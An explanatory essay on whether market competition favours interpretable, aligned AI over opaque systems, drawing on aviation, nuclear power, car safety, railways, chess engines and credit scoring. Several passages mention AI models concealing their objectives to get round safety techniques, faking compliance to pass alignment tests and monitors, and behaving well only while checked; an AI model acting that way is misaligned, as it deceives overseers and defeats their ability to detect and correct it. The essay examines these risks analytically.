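# Whether competitive pressures favour transparent and aligned AI systems over opaque ones

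## What does it mean for competition to favour one kind of AI system?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, skilled staff, investment and government support. That competition affects which AI systems people buy, which designs rival companies copy and which ones fall out of use. Economists, computer scientists and the companies themselves disagree about whether it will lead to systems that people can understand and rely on, or to systems that perform well for reasons nobody can explain and that may not do what their makers intended.

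On the hopeful view, competition favours trustworthy AI systems because buyers prefer them. An accounting assistant that invents figures will lose customers to one that does not, so a company that wants those customers has to make its product trustworthy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the economics. If buyers know how safe products are and prefer the safer ones, they refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and the maker of an unsafe product also damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. The paper also argues that competition can have the opposite effect, known as a race to the bottom. Testing takes time, so a company that does less of it reaches the market sooner. Its rivals cut their own testing to keep up, and all of them end in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with riskier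 products.

Specialists have not settled the matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. One anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms know that outsized harms are probable. According to another comment in the study, however, developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash that would follow.

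Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, partly holds both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and argued that it can be counteracted by a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers until other companies match them. He has an obvious stake in this being true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race to the bottom is real and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race.

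Competition favours a kind of AI system when such systems spread faster than the alternatives, whether through sales, copying, funding or law. Anything that causes this difference is called a selection pressure, a term from biology. Nobody has to intend the result. A hospital that picks the cheaper of two diagnostic programs and a start-up that imitates last year's best-selling model are each making a sensible choice for itself, but thousands of such choices may together produce a kind of AI that none of the choosers would have wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection by the people who deploy and use AI agents among seven sources of risk in groups of interacting systems. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has extended the biological analogy to argue that evolution will favour selfish AI.

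### Specialised, interpretable and aligned systems

People who hope that competition will improve AI usually want it to favour specialised, interpretable or aligned systems. A specialised system does one bounded task, unlike general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A system is interpretable if people can examine its workings well enough to explain and predict what it does, and opaque if even its developers cannot. An aligned system reliably does what its users and developers intend and respects the interests of others. These two requirements of alignment can conflict. For example, a sales program that persuades pensioners to buy useless insurance may be doing what its owner wants while harming its customers.

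Specialisation, interpretability and alignment are separate properties, so a specialised, interpretable system can still be misaligned. For example, a lender might use a one-page scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for each missed payment and for living in a postcode where few people own their homes. Anyone can work out by hand what the scorecard will decide and why, but it turns away reliable borrowers because of their address, which is bad for them and loses the lender good business.

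It is just as ordinary to trust a system that is opaque. Since the 1990s, banks have used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a network reads a particular squiggle as a 7. Banks trust the networks anyway because they can calculate the error rate from a record of very many cheques, and because a misread cheque costs little to correct.

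Evidence that customers reward good behaviour does not show that they reward interpretability. A buyer who is satisfied with a system's track record has no reason to pay extra for a system that experts can inspect. Inspection is worth paying for when failures are too rare to show up in testing, when the system will face situations that are new to it, or when it may behave well only while someone is checking, because a track record doesn't cover these cases.

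### Three senses of transparency

"Transparent" is an even looser word, and competition can favour transparency in one sense while discouraging it in another. In the strictest sense, a transparent system is interpretable, meaning that people can examine its mechanism. Most modern AI systems are neural networks far larger than a cheque reader's, and they are notoriously hard to explain.

In a looser sense, a system is transparent if people can read its reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is useful and easy to use because a supervisor can follow it without knowing anything about the underlying network. But the model produces this text too, and it may not match the computation that led to the answer. Developers can also build models that use latent reasoning, in which the intermediate work is done in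 internal numbers and never put into words.

Disclosure is what a developer tells outsiders. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing how Anthropic's "pretraining loss" has fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and it is a fair guide to the strength of the raw model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve in return for a similar disclosure a month earlier, when Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at the rival company OpenAI, published OpenAI's curve and proposed that developers use such measurements to set limits on their own progress. Labs rarely share data of this kind, so the exchange is a small example of rivals copying each other's openness. The curves show outsiders how quickly the models are improving, but they don't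 explain to anyone, including the developers, why a model gave a particular answer. How much a developer discloses is therefore separate from how well it understands its system.

### Who does the selecting, and what they can observe

Nobody can reward a difference they cannot detect, so it matters who is choosing.

Customers see price, speed and the quality of the answers to their own questions, but not a fault that appears once in a hundred thousand uses. Askell and colleagues compare them to people who depend on aviation software but cannot evaluate it. Customers can wait for failures to come to light, but then somebody has to suffer those failures first. They may also pay for systems that only look safe. The essay *Want to win the AGI race?* claims that whoever solves alignment will win the contest to build human-level AI. In the discussion of the essay, one critic objected that a company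 which fixes only the problems that prevent a sale may end up with systems that merely appear safe, and may fool itself as well. A defender answered that government rules, public advocacy and industry standards could raise the standard that products must meet to sell, which implies that customers alone will not raise it enough.

In theory, competition can help users without favouring aligned systems. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models a user who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way. If the user's goals are close to some weighted blend of the systems' goals, competition between the systems can give the user much of the benefit of an aligned one.

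Developers select too, each time they decide which of their own models to build on and which rival to imitate. They know more about their own systems than anyone else does, but not everything. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Developers also see their rivals' published methods, test scores and prices, and whom good recruits choose to work for. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. That is believable, but it can spread only practices that job candidates have heard of. Test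 scores have a similar weakness. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats selection pressure as the weight developers give to a model's performance when choosing what to build the next generation from, and when an alignment test measures that performance, a model that passes by faking survives alongside one that passes honestly.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and investors have had an unusually good view of the company since. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Investors can read there how the company decides whether to delay or restrict a release, but not whether anyone would use that power when it costs money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised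 them to ask who at the company can insist on missing a revenue target, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

States can demand documents that customers never see. But they may lack the expertise to judge a system, and Askell and colleagues warn that they are then liable to regulate too harshly or too gently. States are also large customers with their own preferences. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government, as a buyer, was selecting against a restriction meant to protect other people.

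Insurers set prices using past claims, but there are none for the worst AI accidents. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Courts can compel a company to hand over its internal files, but only after the harm has happened, and a judgment is only useful if the defendant can pay it.

### Who bears the cost

An alignment tax is whatever performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Security measures can require similar sacrifices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted a delay to protect a new model from theft, and warned that such measures may slow it down against competitors. The tax can also be negative. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) makes this point with the raw language models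 produced by the first stage of training, which continue any text they are given and are close to useless for most paid work. Further training to follow instructions greatly narrows what they will write, and that narrowing made them worth buying. This is a good argument about alignment that customers notice, but it gives no reason to expect a negative tax on precautions that benefit someone else.

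An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a sale. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* starts from Smith's baker, who makes good bread out of self-interest because his customers eat what they buy. Self-interest works less well for car brakes. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians who had never bought one. Self-interest works even less well for some AI products. When a court buys software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, a biased estimate harms the defendant and costs the vendor nothing unless someone makes it pay. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the company wrote at great length about dangers to its shareholders but little about dangers to everyone else. Securities law requires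 companies to disclose only the dangers to shareholders.

A small advantage can grow into a large difference in market share, even if no customer makes a dramatic choice. Suppose two companies start with half of a market each. One sells an interpretable system. The other sells an opaque system that does the job slightly better, so the ratio of its sales to its rival's grows by 5% with every release. After 20 releases, the opaque system outsells its rival by 1.05^20, or about 2.65, to 1, which gives it about 73% of the market.

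Now suppose that each release of the opaque system has a 1% chance of a failure costing five times what the release is worth, and that the interpretable system avoids such failures because its makers can spot the fault in time. The average cost is 0.01 × 5, or 5% of the release's value, which cancels the opaque system's advantage if its maker bears the whole loss. If bankruptcy or a gap in the law leaves the maker paying only a fifth of the loss, its average cost drops to 1%, the opaque system keeps a lead of about 4% per release, and after 20 releases it has about 69% of the market. If bystanders bear the whole loss, its share returns to 73%.

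Luck makes the problem worse, because an opaque design with a 1% chance of failure per release has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting through 20 releases without one. So even where the maker is liable for the full cost of any failure, rivals and investors will see the opaque design win about four times out of five, and they are likely to copy it.

Whether competition favours the interpretable system in this example depends on three factors, which also matter for alignment. The first is the size of the tax, which was 5% here but could be zero or negative elsewhere. The second is whether buyers can see the difference between the two products. Customers who knew about the failures and expected to bear the cost themselves would demand a 5% discount, and the opaque system would lose its lead even without court action. The third is who pays when something goes wrong. Askell and colleagues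 think this is the most likely reason why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of the failures they cause.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a more formal model with much the same structure. Aligned AI systems leave some share of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones keep everything. Misaligned systems spread if and only if the share that aligned systems give up is larger than the chance of detecting a misaligned system multiplied by the fraction of its resources it forfeits when detected. In this model, a harsher penalty can therefore make up for poor detection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds a complication that limits this. The monitors in its model sometimes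 punish compliant systems by mistake, while systems that convincingly fake compliance escape punishment altogether, so beyond a certain severity each increase in the penalty helps the systems that fake compliance.

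## Did competition make earlier technologies safer?

Flying became far safer over half a century in which airlines and aircraft makers competed hard for business. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) cite this record, and that of nuclear power, against Hendrycks's argument that competition will produce dangerous AI. They conclude that competition need not erode safety, provided that strict regulation, liability law and buyers who want safety determine which products succeed.

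If regulators and courts made aviation safer, its record is an argument for them and tells us little about what a market does by itself. Cars and railways help separate the effects of competition from those of regulators and courts, because carmakers and railroad companies competed for decades before governments intervened. In each case it matters what the safer design cost, whether buyers could recognise it, who got hurt without it and what finally led companies to adopt it.

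### Aviation

In the 1970s, roughly one in every 350,000 boardings of a commercial flight ended in the passenger's death. By about 2020, fewer than one in ten million did. Boudry and Friederich attribute much of this improvement to passengers' demand for safety. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, and a careless airline can go out of business. Boudry and Friederich's example is Pan Am. Its security failures came to light after a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, and it went bankrupt after costly legal settlements.

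Passengers may deserve less credit for airline safety than this suggests. Most choose a flight by price and timetable and could not name the type of aircraft, let alone judge its maintenance. Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than a rival, because talk of crashes puts people off flying altogether. Pan Am had also been losing money for years before Lockerbie, and the settlements came through the courts.

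Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and regulation, and here the case is stronger. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads an investigation under an international convention, and the countries of the manufacturer and the airline take part. The aim is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish what they find, so Airbus learns from Boeing's crashes. Regulators can then impose the remedy on every operator at once, so no airline loses ground to a rival by complying. After 1978, the US government stopped setting air fares and routes, which sharply increased competition, but it continued to regulate safety and the accident rate kept falling.

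The best-known failure of the system is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in response to a competing Airbus plane. Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines in December 2010, and the following summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but chose the quicker and cheaper option of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two of that kind.

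Having the 737 MAX's flight-control software use both sensors would have cost little, but simulator training for pilots was expensive. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without such training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if it proved necessary. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not understand how powerful the software had become. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

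Airlines kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX for more than four months after the first crash. Neither they nor their passengers could see how dangerous the design was. It took regulators, beginning with China's, to ground the plane. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing about $20 billion. Even a penalty that large deters only managers who know they are taking the risk.

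### Nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear power became safer, although some early critics had expected companies to compete by building cheap reactors and neglecting safety. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting major accidents and waste disposal, and the calculated likelihood of damage to a reactor's core has fallen over the decades.

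Nuclear power offers only weak evidence about competition, because the industry had little of it. Most American reactors belonged to utilities with regional monopolies and state-controlled prices, and a single state-owned company ran the reactors in France. A better test came around 2000, when the utilities sold nearly half of the American reactors to companies that had to compete to sell their power. The reactors' safety did not deteriorate, but they still had the same federal regulator.

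Reactor owners also had an unusual reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants, because public anger over one bad operator could have shut all of them. They had money at stake too, since federal law requires every other reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

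Competition had more to do with which type of reactor prevailed, and the winner was not obviously the best. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going, dominate the world market. The economist Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that specialists considered the design inferior to others, and attributed its success to dynamic increasing returns. Manufacturers learn from each reactor how to build the next one better and more cheaply, so whichever design gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Light water got ahead because the US Navy had developed it for submarines, where compactness matters far more than in a power station. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, manufacturers of light-water plants already had years of experience.

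*Pressuring light water*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, accepts this account and adds that gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate at first. It is impossible to know whether gas-cooled reactors would have been safer, because nobody ran them on the same scale for as long. The episode does show that a design can win a market for reasons unrelated to its eventual customers' needs.

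Nuclear power's good safety record has not won it many customers. Its share of the world's electricity is now about half what it was in the mid-1990s. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who blame excessive safety rules for holding it back. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution. But the people who breathe the smoke have no say in which power station a utility builds, and for most of coal's history the owners of coal plants have not compensated them for the harm.

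### Seat belts, airbags and crash ratings

Car buyers, unlike people who live near a coal plant, choose protection for themselves. Ford tested how much they would pay for it. For its 1956 models, it fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of a crash's force, offered seat belts and padding as extras, and devoted a third of an enlarged advertising budget to safety. Within months it went back to advertising style and horsepower. Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", a view repeated in The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

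In *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) disputed that verdict. Ford's share of the American market rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while sales fell across the industry. About 11% of Ford's buyers ordered belts, and Ford reported that 45% ordered padding, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. The campaign also pushed General Motors, which had dismissed belts and planned not to provide them, into offering them as an option.

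These figures refute the idea that safety drove customers away, but they don't show that the market would have put belts in every car. Nearly nine in ten buyers declined belts, although each cost Ford only about $5 to supply and customers could have belts and padding together for $25. People who had belts didn't necessarily wear them, either. Nash, another manufacturer, installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Ronan estimated that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the following decade, but that figure assumes almost everyone would otherwise have had belts and worn them.

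Buyers were also badly informed. Being ejected from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of a serious injury, but many buyers believed it was safer to be thrown clear. Those who wanted a belt could not tell a good one from a bad one. Ronan reports that Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands in 1956 and rejected 26 of them, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered with their own cars. The manufacturers' association, in which General Motors was the dominant member, had opposed a common standard as premature.

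Federal rules required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, but only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984. Other states followed, and more than 90% of people in front seats now wear them.

Airbags had a similar start. General Motors offered them in the mid-1970s but stopped after selling about 10,000 cars with them. In the 1980s the government required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, which drivers hated. Chrysler chose airbags, made them standard and advertised them. The rule had created a market for airbags, and competition then put them in most new cars before Congress made them compulsory in the late 1990s.

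Published crash tests came closest to making the market improve safety by itself, because they let buyers see which cars were safer. The first European ratings, in 1997, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four, and Rover stopped making it within the year. A few months after the first ratings, a Volvo earned four stars, which manufacturers had said no car could do under such severe tests.

Manufacturers design their products to do well on the tests used to rate them. In 2012 a testing institute funded by American insurers began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver.

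### Heavy vehicles

Crash ratings show buyers how well a car protects the people inside it, but a heavy vehicle may protect them by shifting harm to other people. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more sharply, so extra weight in one vehicle protects its driver but endangers the other driver.

In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer used police records from eight US states to measure the danger that heavier vehicles pose to others. The records covered 4.8 million collisions, according to NBER's summary, *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. About one collision in 530 killed someone. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death by 47%, which would make it about one in 360. The two economists calculated that charging drivers for the total risk their vehicles impose on others would require a tax of roughly $1.08 per gallon of petrol.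 Without such a charge, people buy heavier vehicles than they would if they bore the full cost. The average car on American roads was about 530 pounds heavier in 2008 than in 1988.

More recent figures suggest that buyers of the heaviest vehicles gain little protection from the extra weight. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the insurers' testing institute, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares recent models. For cars below the average weight of 4,000 pounds, another 500 pounds meant 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers for every million vehicles registered for a year, and at most one more among drivers of the cars they hit. Pickups were still growing heavier, although for those above the average weight, the same 500 pounds meant at most one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more among drivers of the cars they hit.

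One part of the problem shrank without a change in the law. In crashes, SUVs and pickups used to ride up over the bonnets of smaller cars because their crash-absorbing structures sat too high. From 2009 manufacturers lowered or realigned those structures under a voluntary agreement that IIHS had helped to broker. Between 2011 and 2016, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. Between 2017 and 2022 they were 20% more likely to die, and IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight* reports no extra risk for SUVs as a whole. Pickups remained nearly twice as deadly as cars.

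This is good evidence that companies will sometimes protect people who are not their customers, at least when it costs them little. Buyers gave up nothing they cared about, since an SUV with a better-aligned frame is just as big as before. The manufacturers also acted together, so none of them bore a cost that its rivals avoided. Making pickups lighter would mean selling people something different from what they want, and no voluntary agreement has achieved that.

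### Railway couplers and brakes

On the railroads, the people in danger worked for the companies that chose the equipment. In the early 1890s, a brakeman joining two American freight cars commonly stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen walked along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a handbrake on each. McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died in 1893, and that people often judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

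Safer equipment already existed. George Westinghouse had patented his first air brake in 1869, and more than 2,000 locomotives had his automatic version by 1880, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Around 1887 he adapted it for long freight trains. Ely Janney's automatic coupler locked two cars together on contact, so nobody had to stand between them. The historian Aldrich notes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that such brakes and couplers also made the railroads more productive, and that companies began to install them after 1888. The commercial incentive to adopt safer equipment therefore preceded the law by five years.

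The incentive was weak, partly because railroads paid so little when workers were hurt. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had known about the danger, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. A death cost a railroad perhaps $200. At that price, the deaths of 310 trainmen coupling cars in 1893 cost the industry about $62,000, or about six cents for each of its roughly one million freight cars.

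Railroads also constantly exchanged cars, which made conversion harder. An automatic coupler is little use when the next car has a different one, so a company that paid to convert its own fleet gained little until the others converted theirs. Contradictory state laws made matters worse. The railroads had generally opposed safety legislation because of the expense, but by 1891 even they wanted a common standard.

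In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required railroads to use automatic couplers and power brakes from January 1898. Regulators later extended the deadline to August 1900. McDonald lists the casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars in each year. The rates in the last column are those casualties divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Injured per 1,000 |
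|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The injury rate fell by 40% before the original deadline. Some of that may reflect lighter traffic in the depression that began in 1893, and some must reflect railroads preparing for a law they knew was coming. Progress then stalled during the extension. When the extension ran out, the rate fell by 60% in two years. This timing suggests that the railroads would not have finished the job as quickly by themselves.

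The law reduced only the dangers it covered. According to Aldrich's figures, by 1901 coupling accidents killed 0.78 of every thousand American trainmen, almost as low as the British rate of 0.74. But the American death rate from all causes was 7.35 per thousand, compared with 2.21 in Britain, and was higher than it had been in 1895.

### Did competition do it, or the law?

Competition produced many of the safer designs and sometimes began to spread them. Westinghouse and Janney hoped to profit from their inventions, Ford embarrassed General Motors into offering seat belts, and Chrysler found that it could sell airbags. But competition seldom spread safer designs to customers who had not asked for them, or to companies that could leave others to bear the consequences of their accidents.

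Competition did not make American coal mines safer when accidents cost their owners little. Aldrich describes how the owners adopted methods that produced more coal per worker than British methods but killed more miners. Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the death rate in America's bituminous mines rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per thousand workers a year, while Britain's fell from 1.6 to 1.3.

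Then accidents became expensive for employers. A federal law of 1908 raised the cost to a railroad of a worker's death from about $200 to about $2,000, and between 1911 and 1921 most states required employers to compensate injured workers whoever was at fault. Large companies started guarding their machines and hiring safety engineers. In the steel industry, injuries per million hours worked fell from 44 in 1910–13 to 12 in 1937–39. Better lighting and a more stable workforce also made factories safer, so the compensation laws do not explain the whole fall. But the case for liability is much more convincing because Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect among small firms, which paid essentially the same insurance premium however many accidents they had.

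On this evidence, Boudry and Friederich are right that safety can improve under fierce competition. Their examples give less support to the hope that competition causes the improvement. With aviation, railroads and seat belts, safer designs reached everyone mainly because of the law, and companies competed within the limits it set.

### How far AI resembles these technologies

Boudry and Friederich themselves doubt that regulation can do for AI what it did for aircraft and reactors, and they give two reasons.

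One is that AI has so many uses. Nuclear regulators know which accidents to worry about, such as a loss of coolant that lets the core melt, and engineers can trace every sequence of faults that would lead to one. Inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on the few plants able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A general-purpose AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or seize computing resources for itself, and there are presumably dangers that nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich reply that many uses also mean many rounds of testing and many regulators, all of which shape the system. That is a fair point, but they are arguing that AI will not become selfish, and a system with no selfish drives can still fail in a way that none of those tests covered, as the SUVs did on the passenger's side.

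Their other reason is that AI systems are opaque, whereas engineers understand why an aircraft flies. Boudry and Friederich answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeders still decided which ones reproduced, and Boudry repeated in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that much depends on who has that control. They concede that breeding in ignorance sometimes went wrong, as with potatoes that turned out to be poisonous. Even that precedent is somewhat encouraging, because chemists can measure the poison in a potato without understanding its genes. It is less encouraging for faults that tests don't detect. Investigators could explain what happened to the 737 MAX because engineers could examine the software and determine exactly what it did with a bad sensor reading. An investigator of an AI accident may have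 a complete record of what the system did and still not know why it did it, or whether retraining has fixed the fault.

### The conditions for success

Where safety improved, someone other than the seller had usually counted the casualties and published the results. The Interstate Commerce Commission's first accident statistics appeared in 1889 and 1890, shortly before the Safety Appliance Act. Researchers at Cornell University studied car crashes before Ford tried to sell seat belts, and crash investigators and testing institutes have continued that work. Without such figures, the railroads could blame accidents on careless brakemen, and General Motors could say, as its safety engineer did, that nobody knew whether seat belts were any good.

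The companies also had to bear the cost of the harm. Aircraft makers do, because a crash frightens customers and leads to lawsuits and groundings. Railroads began to when a brakeman's death became ten times as expensive for them. Makers of heavy pickups still bear little of the cost of the harm their trucks cause.

Having an affordable remedy already available helped a great deal. The automatic coupler existed before Congress acted, and a seat belt cost $5. Companies also needed a way to coordinate when taking a precaution alone would have put a company at a disadvantage or been useless. Congress provided one for the railroads, while the SUV makers used a voluntary agreement.

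All of these industries also learned from accidents that were small enough to survive and frequent enough to count. Even with thousands of brakemen injured each year, about three decades passed between the first calls for railway safety laws and the point when the couplers were in place.

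## Have inspectable and specialised systems held their own against opaque general ones?

Developers once wrote the leading AI programs as explicit rules, like the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition has steadily pushed them away from this approach. In his account, they next chose which features of a problem a program should consider and let it learn how much weight to give each one. They then turned to deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers find the features themselves, at first from examples people had labelled and more recently from raw text. Each step improved performance and left people with less oversight of how the program worked.

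This is a fair description of the best-known AI systems, but other fields may not have had to trade transparency for performance. If developers gave up transparency because opaque systems performed better, inspectable programs should lose wherever buyers can compare results. They lost completely in chess but have largely held their own in lending.

### Chess

Hendrycks's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them using some 8,000 patterns that its designers had built into its chips. The designers could read all of those patterns, although they could not foresee what the machine would play. In the first game of the match, Deep Blue made a rook move that baffled Kasparov, who suspected deep strategy. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told the writer Nate Silver years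 later that a bug had made the program choose a move at random. People with access to the code could trace the fault.

Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, worked in much the same way until 2020. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The program scored each position using a long list of features chosen by experts, such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. It looked many moves ahead, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Users could ask for a table showing how much each feature had contributed to a score.

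AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, had no such list. It was given the rules of chess and played against itself, starting with random moves. From the results, a neural network learned to estimate which moves were promising in any position and how the game was likely to end. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

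AlphaZero scored 64% in a match against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that critics contested the conditions. For example, both programs had a fixed minute for each move, which made Stockfish's time-management routines useless. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero still won clearly, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games, though its lead was only about 50 Elo points.

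Stockfish's developers provided a cleaner comparison in August 2020, when they replaced the program's hand-written scoring with a small neural network and left the rest mostly unchanged. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the neural version won 24,193 of 60,000 fast games and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and more computing power, the lead was 89 points. The new version ran on ordinary computers, so the only loss users were likely to notice was the ability to see why a position got its score.

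The gap then widened. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that reproduces the project's documentation, puts the hand-written scoring about 250 Elo points behind the neural one. A program that far behind would score about 19% in a match. The developers kept the hand-written code for three years, hoping its chess knowledge might improve the network, but it never did, and they deleted it in August 2023. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the code made up roughly a quarter of the program, and removing it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo points.

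Some users objected, including the chess player who copied out the documentation. That player complained that people use engines "like sheep" and wanted one that would help them understand the game. But Stockfish's developers test proposed changes over tens of thousands of games, and a change that made the program easier to understand but weaker at chess would fail.

Chess suits opaque programs unusually well because none of the reasons for paying extra for inspection apply. Developers can measure tiny differences in quality between programs at almost no cost, the rules never change, and a bad move injures nobody.

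### Credit scoring

When a lender in the United States refuses a credit application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require the lender to state specific reasons, as a federal notice published by Justia (2024) sets out. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough, according to the wording quoted in JD Supra's *CFPB Continues Scrutiny of Algorithmic Technology*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons.

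A lender that uses a scorecard can easily give the reasons for its decision. If an applicant lost 40 points for missed payments and 15 for a short credit history, those are the actual reasons. A lender that uses a neural network needs a second program to estimate which inputs mattered. The law allows this because it requires lenders to give reasons, not to use an inspectable model.

It is hard to establish whether such estimated reasons are true. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed a test. If an explanation correctly describes the effect of each input, adding those effects together should roughly reproduce the model's predictions. They tried this with four popular methods on 13 real datasets and found that the best method depended on how closely the inputs were related. They also deliberately damaged some explanations, and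 the damaged versions scored higher than the intact ones on a few established quality measures. A lender could therefore send out reasons that look specific but are wrong, and have trouble finding out.

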